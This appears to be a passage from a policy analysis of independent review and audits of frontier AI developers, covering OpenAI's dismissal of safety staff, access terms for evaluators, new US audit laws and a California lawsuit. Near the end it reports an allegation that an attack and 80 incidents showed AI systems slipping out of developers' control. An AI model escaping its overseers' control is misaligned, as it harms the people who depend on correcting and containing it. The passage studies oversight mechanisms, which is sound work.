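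In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. A spokesperson said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working with independent assessors. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

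The two accounts may describe the same conduct. An employee who gives an evaluator a document without permission breaks a rule on sensitive information but also helps the evaluator. Whether the punishment was fair depends on what the three shared and what OpenAI had authorised. No neutral party has published an account of either.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may have discouraged other staff from talking to reviewers. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. He has a stake in that claim, but an employee who tells a reviewer about an unreported incident now has more reason to fear for her job, while she probably loses nothing by keeping quiet. Staff are also the people most likely to know that a missing record exists, so their silence harms a report's completeness more than its accuracy.

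### Do strict terms deter volunteers?

The best argument for accepting narrow terms is that review is voluntary, and developers may refuse it if reviewers insist on seeing everything. Charnock and colleagues list three concerns developers have about embedded assessments: reviewers might see trade secrets, they might uncover something that damages the company's reputation or leads to a lawsuit, and they take up staff time.

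Suppose ten companies have had 50 incidents each, and a review on easy terms would reveal a fifth of them, or 100 in all. A review on strict terms would reveal every incident at any company that agreed to it, so it would reveal 150 even if only three companies agreed. But the companies with the least to hide are the most likely to agree. If those three had ten incidents each and the other seven had the remaining 470, the strict review would reveal 30 incidents, while the easy one would still reveal 100.

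No one has measured how many AI developers would withdraw from review. OpenAI's conduct partly fits the argument, because Altman publicly promised employee-like access and the company then signed contracts that gave much less. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to retreat from quietly. Balesni recalled asking, before he left, why OpenAI was still negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised.

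One reply is that outsiders would notice a refusal. They know which few companies build the most capable models and that several have had serious incidents, so silence from one of them would look bad, as in the unravelling argument. Altman made his promise soon after Amodei's, which suggests that developers feel pressure to match one another. But that pressure works better on visible promises than on contract details, which fewer people read.

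Another reply is that developers can protect secrets without hiding records. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the work on site, limiting what reviewers can take away and making them wait before they join a competitor. They would let a developer redact sensitive material from a report but not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo's agreement contains a similar rule. These measures address the fear of theft much better than the fear of embarrassment, since a thorough review is bound to embarrass a developer if there is something embarrassing to find.

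The argument is therefore a good reason to start with limited pilots, but not to substitute them for full access. It also stops applying once the law requires a review, because a developer can no longer avoid one by refusing.

### Audits required by law

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes outside audits with four levels of assurance. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, while at the highest they could rule out any deception that would change their conclusions. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and considers the top two not yet feasible. So even a willing developer could not currently prove to outsiders that its incident record was complete.

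The proposal also includes standard contracts, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. This body could serve the same purpose as Gujarat's back-checkers if it repeated some of the auditors' work, but it would be less effective if it only inspected their qualifications.

American states have started to legislate, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe:

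| Measure | Status | Must developers undergo review? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, a yearly audit of large developers from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Passed September 2026 | No, it sets up a process for approving reviewers |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | It starts a pilot with up to five reviewers |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Yes, every six months, if Congress passes it |

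The Illinois law makes audits compulsory, but it requires each developer to "annually retain a third party", in the wording Charnock and colleagues quote, so the developer hires its own auditor. Gujarat's old system was also compulsory and let plants hire their auditors, and false readings were common. Among other things, the Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complies with rules for a safety framework that the developer writes itself, which gives the developer some influence over the audit's scope as well.

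Supporters of the federal bill expect it to shift expertise outside the developers. Fortune (2026) published an argument that required reviews would create a market for verification, which would draw engineers and auditors into that work. This could weaken the developers' bargaining power, because a reviewer with many clients depends less on any one of them. But the developers might keep that power, because only a few companies build the most capable models, and a reviewer that specialised in those models would still have few clients.

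None of these audit rules by itself makes a developer record an incident it has not noticed. According to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight*, 400 scientists called in October for an international body to set standards for isolating dangerous models during tests and to keep a register of significant security incidents. The register, which would eventually become public, would give auditors a list to check against developers' logs. But unless someone also searched the logs, it would have the same gaps as the developers' reports.

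A lawsuit may open some of those logs sooner. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That number is an allegation, and nobody outside the case can yet compare it with the cases OpenAI has published, because the state and the company may define an incident differently. A court can order a company to hand over records, including ones that no invited reviewer knew to ask for. It can also keep those records sealed, and then the public might learn only how many incidents the state proved.
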